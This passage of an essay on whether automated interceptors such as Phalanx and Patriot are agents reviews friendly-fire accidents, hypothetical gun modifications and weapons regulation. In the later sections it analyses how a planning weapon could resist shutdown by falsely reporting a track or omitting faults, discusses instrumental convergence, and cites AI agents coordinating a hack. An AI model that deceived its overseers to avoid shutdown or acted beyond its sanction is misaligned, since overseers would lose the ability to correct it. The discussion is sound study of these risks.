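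The machine had measured the height correctly, and people had misread or misreported it. In a sense, the crew took the intentional stance towards the aircraft. They expected an attack, treated the contact as an attacker and interpreted what they heard to fit. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of operators' role in air defence, groups the case with the Patriot losses as an example of problems between people and machines. But the causes differed, because the crews in 2003 accepted false labels from a computer, whereas in 1988 the correct height was available and did not change the decision.

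Aegis was also involved on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two friendly F/A-18s in the Red Sea. The ship was defending the carrier *Harry S. Truman* against Houthi drones and missiles, and the jets were returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) reports no serious injuries.

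The investigators' findings are more detailed than in most of these cases, although the Navy redacted parts of the report. The returning jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew believed they were anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed for about three hours that evening. The identification system had also been breaking down for weeks, and the crew on duty did not know it was down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

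The label "unknown" was weak evidence of a threat that night because the identification system was faulty. A missing friendly reply is suspicious when the system works, but when it fails, no aircraft gives a reply. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators, who described the crew's mistake as "expectation and false belief" that the equipment worked. A sailor who knew about the fault could have predicted from the design that friendly jets would lack friendly labels, but would have had to understand people to predict that the captain would then fire.

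The Navy held the captain responsible for the decision and relieved him of command. Investigators found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shot, according to Task & Purpose. But the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and the fault in the identification system also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting problems in Aegis. In 2005, the board that examined Patriot was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed friend-or-foe identification, and it was still failing nearly twenty years later.

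### Reports from the 2026 fighting

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first statement from the US regional command, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation.

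Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* points out that the original statement never specified whether the missiles came from the ground or the air, though many readers would take "air defences" to mean missile batteries on the ground. Later reports, citing unnamed officials, suggest that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the jets while responding to Iranian drones. The command has not confirmed this, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. If these reports are right, no automated interceptor was involved. New Lines had drawn a lesson about AI from the incident while conceding that its cause might not emerge soon.

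The most recent loss also does not appear to involve an interceptor. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after what the command calls "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot survived, and the finding is preliminary. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, still attributes the March losses to Kuwaiti air defences. The incidents show that pilots also shoot at their own side, but neither is yet evidence for or against any view of automated weapons.

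### How the two stances compare

The table covers the main accidents whose causes are reasonably well established. The last two columns describe what the machine did, so they do not apply to *Vincennes*, where the crew's judgement was at fault.

| Case | Killed | What failed | Could its goal have predicted this? | Could its design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | 37 | Settings: the gun was on standby | No | Yes |
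| *El Paso*, 1989 | 1 | Threat filter and kill assessment | No | Yes |
| *Jarrett*, 1991 | 0 | Threat filter, settings or radar | No | Not from the published tests |
| Dhahran, 1991 | 28 | Software | No | Yes, for someone who knew about the drift |
| *Yūgiri*, 1996 | 0 | Human order, with no identification | No | Yes |
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Identification | No | In general terms, from earlier tests |
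| F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | False track or label, settings, human order | No | The launch, but not what it hit |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | 0 | Identification, human order | No | The missing labels, but not the order |

The design stance does much better, though the comparison is not quite fair. By definition, a machine in an accident did not do what its owners wanted, so predictions based on its purpose were bound to fail. In an equally long list of successes like *Gravely*'s, the two stances would agree nearly every time. The table supports the narrower conclusion that knowing an interceptor's purpose helps little in predicting how it will fail.

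Hindsight also favours the design stance. We now know which rule or fault mattered in each case, but a technician in 1991 would have had to pick out the clock from thousands of details. Nobody predicted the accidents from the design, so the claim that someone could have is only weak support for the stance.

We cannot infer from these cases how often interceptors fail. There are only a few, they became known because something went wrong, and many successful engagements are secret. The board's full report on Patriot is also classified. In 1991, American commanders chose not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared this might shut the system down. The data that revealed the clock error came from Israeli units that did use recorders.

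### Were crews worse off for trusting the machine?

If crews treat an interceptor as a competent judge, they may stop checking its judgements. Hawley (2007) thinks roughly this happened to Patriot's operators before 2003. In his account, designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what the rest was. Tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach the operators. After the 1991 war, the Army was proud of Patriot and encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question". Crews practised fixed drills, and inexperienced soldiers often held the key positions.

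Other evidence supports parts of Hawley's explanation. The Defense Science Board also found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that, in a briefing that year, the Army said twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about using Patriot in automatic mode, so he did not invent his explanation after the event. The warning gives him some credibility, but it also gives him a reason to want to be proved right.

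One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would have been in the way. This origin helps to explain why trust in the mode was misplaced, since Patriot works in lower and much busier skies.

How much a crew should trust a label depends on those surroundings as well as on the machine. Suppose that Patriot recognises every missile and wrongly labels a friendly aircraft as a missile on one sortie in 20,500. These rates are invented, chosen to match the two losses in 41,000 sorties. With nine real missiles and 41,000 sorties, Patriot would apply the label "missile" eleven times, twice to friendly aircraft, so the label would be right 82% of the time. With 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, the label would be right 99.8% of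 the time, even though the machine's error rate was the same.

A crew that thinks of the machine as a good or bad judge is likely to miss this, because we tend to expect a good judge to be equally reliable everywhere. If the crew instead treats the label as the output of a procedure with a known error rate, it has a reason to ask how many friendly aircraft are in the sky.

It is harder to show that thinking of Patriot as a judge caused the losses. Nobody measured what the operators believed about the machine before they fired. They may have deferred to it because they were trained to, because they did not know about its faults, or because they had no time to do anything else. None of these reasons requires seeing it as an agent, since soldiers can also over-trust a compass. The Patriot crews and trainers interviewed in 2019 worried more about poor understanding than about uncritical trust,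 although the two are difficult to separate in practice.

*Gettysburg* is a clearer case of a crew over-trusting equipment that had made no judgement. Investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense (2025). But the computer had not declared the jets hostile. The crew trusted that their equipment was working and reached that conclusion themselves.

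People can also die when operators trust a system too little. The people on the airliner that *Vincennes* shot down would have lived if the crew had relied on the altitude their own system recorded. *Stark*'s gun might have stopped at least one missile if it had been in automatic mode, though the crew's main mistake was to expect no attack. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came.

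Hawley recommends that crews practise on difficult cases in which the system goes wrong, so that they learn from experience when it is reliable and when it needs checking. This amounts to teaching them what Dennett calls the design stance, though Hawley does not use the term. The Army has partly adopted this approach. It accepts that the system can be wrong, and crews now learn to query how it classified a track. But in 2017 Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for.

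## Would a more agent-like interceptor be more dangerous?

None of the weapons in those accidents meets Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, so we can't tell from the accidents whether an interceptor that came closer to meeting those conditions would be more dangerous. Instead, we can take an ordinary Phalanx in automatic mode, change one feature at a time, and ask whether each change brings the gun closer to agency and whether it makes the gun more dangerous.

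In this section, danger means the risk that the gun harms people it should spare, such as the crew of a friendly aircraft, or works against the people it should protect. People also die when the gun misses a missile, so a change that increases this danger might still save more people than it kills. The altered guns and the figures given for them are invented.

### Six changes to a Phalanx

Suppose a mechanical arm on the mount replaces worn barrels and failed circuit boards with spares. The mount is not yet self-maintaining, because nothing in it maintains the arm. If it could also make parts for the arm and restore everything else that wears out, its processes would sustain one another in much the way the 2009 account requires. This would take the gun further towards agency on that account than any other change considered here. Yet it would still treat radar contacts exactly as before, firing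 at the friendly aircraft and ignoring the slow drone, so taking the intentional stance would not help us predict its shooting any better.

Self-repair might make the gun safer, since worn barrels scatter rounds more widely. But it could do harm if a sailor unplugged a cable to disable the gun and the repair arm, treating the loose cable as damage, plugged it back in. A lock out of the arm's reach would prevent this.

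Widening the engagement envelope makes the gun more dangerous to friendly aircraft without making it more agent-like. If the crew lower the minimum target speed from 100 metres a second to 40, the gun will fire at an explosive drone flying at 50, but also at a friendly helicopter approaching at 70. If engineers double the gun's range, it covers four times the area of sea and, if traffic is evenly spread, four times as many friendly aircraft. The gun still applies the same three tests with different numbers. It is no closer to maintaining itself, and people can predict what it will do without attributing beliefs to it.

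Now let the gun learn its minimum speed after deployment. Each time the crew confirm an attack, the computer moves the minimum a fifth of the way towards a speed 10 metres a second below the attacker's. If it starts at 100 and every attacker is a drone flying at 50, the minimum after *n* drones is

$$m_n = 40 + 60 \times 0.8^n$$

After four drones, the minimum has fallen to 65, so the friendly helicopter passes the filter. The drones don't pass until nine of them have brought the minimum below 50. The next five drones therefore get through while the gun already threatens the helicopter, although no sailor has changed the settings. An enemy who knew the learning rule could exploit it.

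This gun is more of a believer than the ordinary one by Dennett's test, because it eventually responds to slow drones as a human defender would. Experience also changes it, whereas a mistake leaves an ordinary Phalanx unchanged. That is a small step towards normativity, but the crew still decide what counts as an attack, and the mount still doesn't maintain itself. The danger comes from the growing gap between what the gun does and what its crew and testers know about it. Learning could reduce the danger under a different rule, such as one that raised the minimum speed after each friendly flight.

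A designer might instead give the gun the goal of staying operational. Its computer would monitor ammunition, barrel wear and cooling, and rank targets by the threat they posed to the mount. This would strengthen the claim that the gun is the source of its actions, and make it respond to something like a need, as the stricter version of the self-defence test requires. But the designer chose the goal, and listing needs in a program doesn't make the gun's parts sustain one another. On land, a gun with this goal and one burst left would shoot down a shell heading for its own trailer and let another hit the barracks.

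Planning over days makes a much larger difference to the intentional stance. Suppose the computer predicts the results of long sequences of actions and can order ammunition, request maintenance, warn other ships and advise the captain on the course. Bennett asked whether talk of a goal groups together behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common, and here it would. The gun would react less and start more of its interactions itself, but it would be no more self-maintaining.

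A plan can also involve influencing what people do. If the captain usually withdraws the ship when the gun reports a fault, a planner whose goal is to stay in the fight may predict a better result if it leaves the fault out of its report. Most of this danger depends on what the gun can do besides shoot, because a planner that could only turn and fire would have few plans to choose from.

The last change is to remove the crew's control for halting the gun. This affects neither test, since the machine's parts and its responses to contacts stay the same. A sailor who takes three seconds to react to a mistake can use the control to stop a 500-round burst after 225 rounds. The earliest rounds may reach an aircraft in under two seconds, before the sailor reacts, so the control is more useful for stopping the gun from turning to a second wrong target.

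| Change | Closer to agency on the 2009 account? | Easier to predict as a believer? | More dangerous? | Main route to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | Yes, a lot if it covers the whole mount | Hardly | Hardly | Reconnects what a sailor meant to disconnect |
| Wider engagement envelope | No | No | Yes | More friendly aircraft pass the filter |
| Thresholds learned after deployment | Slightly | Yes | Usually | The crew no longer know what the gun will shoot at |
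| Goal of staying operational | Slightly | Slightly | Somewhat | The gun protects itself at others' expense |
| Planning over days | Slightly | Yes, a lot | Yes, if it can do more than shoot | It reaches its goal by means nobody foresaw |
| No way to halt it | No | No | Yes | Nobody can cut a mistake short |

Self-repair brings the gun closer to agency and adds hardly any danger. The gun becomes more dangerous if its envelope is widened or its halt control is lost, but neither change makes it more of an agent. Learning and planning make it more dangerous and more like something that has beliefs, but they do little to make it an agent on the 2009 account.

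The six changes show that either agency or danger can increase without the other, but because they were hand-picked, they can't show how closely the two go together in general. They also leave out combinations of changes, some of which are more dangerous than each change alone. For example, a goal of staying operational does limited harm in a gun that only reacts to radar tracks, but a gun that also planned ahead might classify its own crew as a threat to that goal.

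### A reason to resist shutdown

This combination supports a good argument that the 2009 verdict matters for safety. A fully self-maintaining gun would deteriorate if its crew stopped it for long enough, as a cell does when its chemistry stops. Shutdown would then be bad for the gun by its own standard as well as the Navy's. If the gun could also foresee a shutdown and do something about it, it would have a reason to resist.

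That reason would be hard to remove. Engineers can delete a goal they wrote into a program, but to remove a need that comes from how the machine holds together, they would have to rebuild the machine. They might not even know about the need, since nobody would have written it down.

A stake in its own continuation would not by itself make a machine resist being switched off. Whether it resisted would depend heavily on its other abilities. A bacterium has such a stake but could not recognise an off switch. A dog also has a stake in continuing, yet it lets a vet anaesthetise it for an operation. Some self-maintaining machines might also survive a pause unharmed, as frozen bacteria can.

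Such a stake isn't necessary either. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so if it can work this out, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even though its designers never mentioned survival. Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Intermediate goals such as staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and gaining resources would help with a very wide range of final goals, so capable planners with quite different final goals may converge on the same intermediate ones. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

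The planning Phalanx shows how this could happen. Suppose that its only goal is to destroy as many missiles as possible over the next three days. It expects one missile a day and destroys 90% of them, so it expects to destroy 2.7. The crew mean to switch it off for the first day, which would reduce this to 1.8. The gun could try to prevent that, perhaps by reporting a false track so that the captain keeps the ship on alert. Trying is worthwhile if

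$$p\,(V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}) > c$$

*p* is the chance that the trick works, and *V*<sub>on</sub> and *V*<sub>off</sub> are the expected numbers of missiles destroyed if the gun stays on and if the crew switch it off. *c* is the expected loss from trying the trick, also measured in missiles. If the trick has an even chance of working, the left side is 0.45, so the gun should try it if *c* is less than that. The calculation does not depend on the gun repairing itself or fearing death.

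By the same formula, the gun sometimes has no reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the crew want the day to replace worn barrels, and the gun would hit only half its targets with the old ones. It would then expect to destroy 1.5 missiles by staying on and 1.8 by letting the crew switch it off, so it should prefer the shutdown. If its goal covers only the engagement in progress and the sky is empty, both values are zero and it gains nothing by resisting. Designers could also raise *c* by penalising interference, but a penalty only discourages the kinds of interference they have thought of.

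Another remedy is to make the machine unsure of its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a robot that doesn't know exactly what a person wants. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot's plan is probably bad, so the robot does better by allowing the shutdown. This result depends on how far the robot trusts the person's judgement. Air defence crews do make mistakes, and a gun that rated its crew as error-prone would have less reason to defer to them.

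Instrumental convergence is therefore a tendency of uncertain strength. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that in environments with certain symmetries, most possible goals favour keeping one's options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. But engineers don't pick goals at random. The theorem also concerns machines that choose the best available action, and real machines only do this approximately.

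The convergence argument still undermines the claim that only a self-maintaining machine would have a reason to resist shutdown. Anything that has a goal, believes shutdown would obstruct it, and can plan around the obstacle has such a reason. The intentional stance attributes these states, so Dennett's test is a better guide to this danger than the 2009 account. But passing the test is weak evidence of danger. A chess program that represents only the board may be easy to predict as a player who wants to win, but it cannot represent its own power supply or plan to protect it.

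### Language models as a check

Language models fail the 2009 conditions, so they ought to be safe if failing those conditions makes a machine safe. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a model is not an individual in its own right, because its own activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. It doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it is only partly the source of its interactions. They call it an automaton for conversation, "a library-that-talks". It can carry out tasks with a built-in purpose without having a purpose itself.

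Systems built on such models have nonetheless pursued aims that nobody gave them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, examines an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face over several days.

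A defender of the 2009 account could object that the verdict was on a bare language model, whereas these agents also had tools and could take many steps without a new prompt. This is a fair point about interactional asymmetry, but it doesn't apply to the other two conditions. Tools and a message board do not make a program produce or repair itself, so the agents would still lack the self-maintaining organisation from which norms are supposed to arise.

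The case is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because a hack may have nothing to do with avoiding shutdown. But it is good evidence that a machine can pursue a harmful course for days, and coordinate with others, while failing the 2009 conditions. Interceptors offer no evidence on this part of the feature test, because no Phalanx plans over days.

Barandiaran and Almendros warn against what they call deflationary views, which treat language models as mere statistical machines and blame most of the danger on people who take them for something more. On such a view, the danger would fade once everybody understood what the machines were, but they reply that this disregards what the machines can do. Similarly, a crew who learn that their interceptor is not an agent may trust its labels less, but this doesn't reduce the damage its rounds do.

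### Limiting the job, or widening the definition

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes getting the benefits of advanced AI from many separate services, each performing a particular task with limited resources and time, rather than from a single agent that pursues long-term goals. A translation service, for example, does not need to plan beyond the text it is translating. Drexler argues that such services could together do whatever a general agent could do, including developing better services.

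A Phalanx already resembles one of Drexler's services. It does one job that lasts seconds and keeps no plans between engagements. In the formula for resisting shutdown, the value of staying on is close to zero whenever no target is in range. So Drexler's limits work well against the danger from planning, but they were not meant to stop a bounded machine from doing its job on the wrong object, which is what happened in most of the accidents with Phalanx and Patriot.

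Limits on each part also don't guarantee limits on the whole. A radar service, a service that labels tracks and one that assigns weapons might each be narrow, yet together they could choose what to attack across a whole region. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the chain from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, because software increasingly ties the chain together. If the whole chain is the weapon system, inspectors who checked only the gun would be examining too little of it.

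Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, keep the link between agency and danger by defining agency differently. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of things it can do in the world. They recommend building what they call Scientist AI, which explains and predicts but has little goal-directedness and few affordances.

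Under this definition, planning makes Phalanx more intelligent, and the power to order supplies or advise the captain gives it more affordances. A wider envelope arguably does too, since the gun can then hit more things. Self-repair adds only the ability to mend itself. Agency in this sense therefore corresponds to danger much more closely than agency under the 2009 definition does.

The 2025 definition tracks danger more closely partly because Bengio and colleagues chose factors that bear on danger. That choice is sensible for their purpose, but it means the closer fit isn't a discovery about agency. The two definitions use the same name for different properties. A bacterium fully meets the 2009 definition but has hardly any agency under the 2025 one, while the reverse could be true of a planning system with no needs. Even the 2025 definition doesn't measure an interceptor's danger very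 well. Phalanx has little intelligence, a narrow goal and very few affordances, but it is still dangerous because it can fire 75 rounds a second.

### What weapon rules regulate instead

The US Department of Defense first issued its policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once people switch it on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition. Barandiaran and Almendros use "autonomous" to mean generating one's own norms, which the directive does not require, so they could still class the gun as merely automatic.

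The directive is meant to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to unintended engagements. The causes it lists include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. Most of the accidents with Phalanx and Patriot fit at least one of these causes, none of which requires a machine with a purpose of its own.

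The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a letter to the defence secretary, the US senator Gallego (2026) summarises its procedures as ensuring that weapons function as intended, operate within geographic limits and allow people to end an engagement. These correspond to the table's rows on learning, the envelope and the halt control.

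The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems, including interceptors, that defend a crewed ship or base against fast or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people. This exemption makes sense if the danger depends on a weapon's task and supervision, but it makes little sense as a judgement about agency, because the same gun running the same program could need a review if it were used for unsupervised patrols away from the ship.

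Classifying weapons by human involvement also has a weakness. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires a person to approve each target. Phalanx in manual mode is similar, since its computer does nearly everything in either mode and a sailor can switch between them. Policies can also change faster than machines. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year thereafter. Gallego worries that a quick revision could shorten testing or weaken human judgement, which would add to the danger even if the weapons stayed the same.

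The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a general description such as a certain speed, direction or radar signature. Phalanx's threat filter is such a profile. The ICRC's examples of autonomous weapons include close-in weapon systems, the class Phalanx belongs to, and mines, which it calls unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

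The ICRC is concerned that the person who switches the weapon on can't know in advance exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The laws of war still require people to judge whether each attack is lawful, so a commander has to judge every strike the weapon might make while it is active. This is possible only if the number of possible strikes is small. A commander can just about do it for a Phalanx on the open sea, where missiles are the expected threat and the weapon is set to fire only at fast objects. The task is much harder for a weapon with a wide engagement envelope near a civilian air route.

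The ICRC concludes from this that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It says states should restrict all others by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation, and require supervision and a means of deactivation. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) stresses that the aim is not to ban every autonomous weapon.

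The ICRC is especially concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation. The gun with the learned minimum speed would raise this concern, even though its learning rule fits on one line. A commander who knew the rule could work out the current minimum, which might make the gun predictable in principle. To predict how the minimum would change, though, the commander would also need to know how many drones the enemy was about to send.

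Existing interceptors largely meet the proposed restrictions. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons now in use attack objects such as missiles, operate where there are no civilians, and have a human supervisor who can intervene. The proposed restriction to places without civilians could still be a problem for Phalanx on land, where it protects bases near cities.

None of this is binding international law yet. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). States have discussed them for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous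 weapons* (2026). Decisions need consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed.

The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument. The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft it, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

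According to JURIST, the legal dispute was over whether the existing laws of war are enough. Russia argued that they already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. Deciding whether interceptors are agents would hardly help either side, because both are arguing about what people must do before and after they switch a weapon on.

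### Does agency matter for responsibility?

Agency seems more likely to matter for responsibility. If a gun is an agent, perhaps some of the blame for a mistaken shot belongs to it rather than to the people around it.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that advanced autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The more the aircraft makes its own choices, the less its programmers and commander can foresee or control them, so blaming either would be unfair. The programmers may also have warned that it could attack the wrong targets. Blaming the machine is pointless because it can't suffer, and so nobody can punish it. Since a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

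The argument has little force against a Phalanx with fixed settings. The officer who ordered the *Yūgiri* gun to fire could have known that it could also fire on the aircraft towing the target. Where the tests are known and simple, the people who choose the mode and settings have enough knowledge and control to be responsible for foreseeable results.

The gun with the learned minimum speed is closer to the case Sparrow has in mind. Suppose it shoots down the friendly helicopter after the fourth drone. Neither the engineer who wrote the learning rule nor any sailor chose 65 metres a second. The captain is still responsible for knowingly using a gun whose settings could drift, as long as somebody told the captain about the drift and there was time to check the current value. If neither was true, the responsibility moves back to whoever put the gun into service in that state. Responsibility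 becomes harder to assign as more people and more learning come between the decision and the shot, but this is because people lose knowledge and control, and the learning gun still fails the 2009 conditions.

Sven Nyholm grants in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that self-driving cars and military robots have a limited kind of agency, since they pursue goals in a particular domain by following rules and responding to what they detect. But they do so in collaboration with people who set the goals, supervise the machine and can stop it or change how it works. Nyholm regards these people as the senior partners and therefore as responsible. On this view, one could grant that a Phalanx acts and still hold its crew, its commanders and the Navy responsible for what it does.

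Nyholm's argument doesn't depend on the gun meeting the 2009 conditions, and meeting them would not make it blameworthy. A bacterium is a minimal agent, but nobody blames it for an infection. Responsibility takes at least the ability to understand reasons and act on them, which is far more than minimal agency requires. American policy rests on a similar assumption. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

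The supervision in Nyholm's account has to be real, however. A sailor who watches a Phalanx in automatic mode and has three seconds to notice a mistake is barely supervising it, and one who has no halt control isn't supervising it at all. In both cases, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided in advance to rely on that arrangement.
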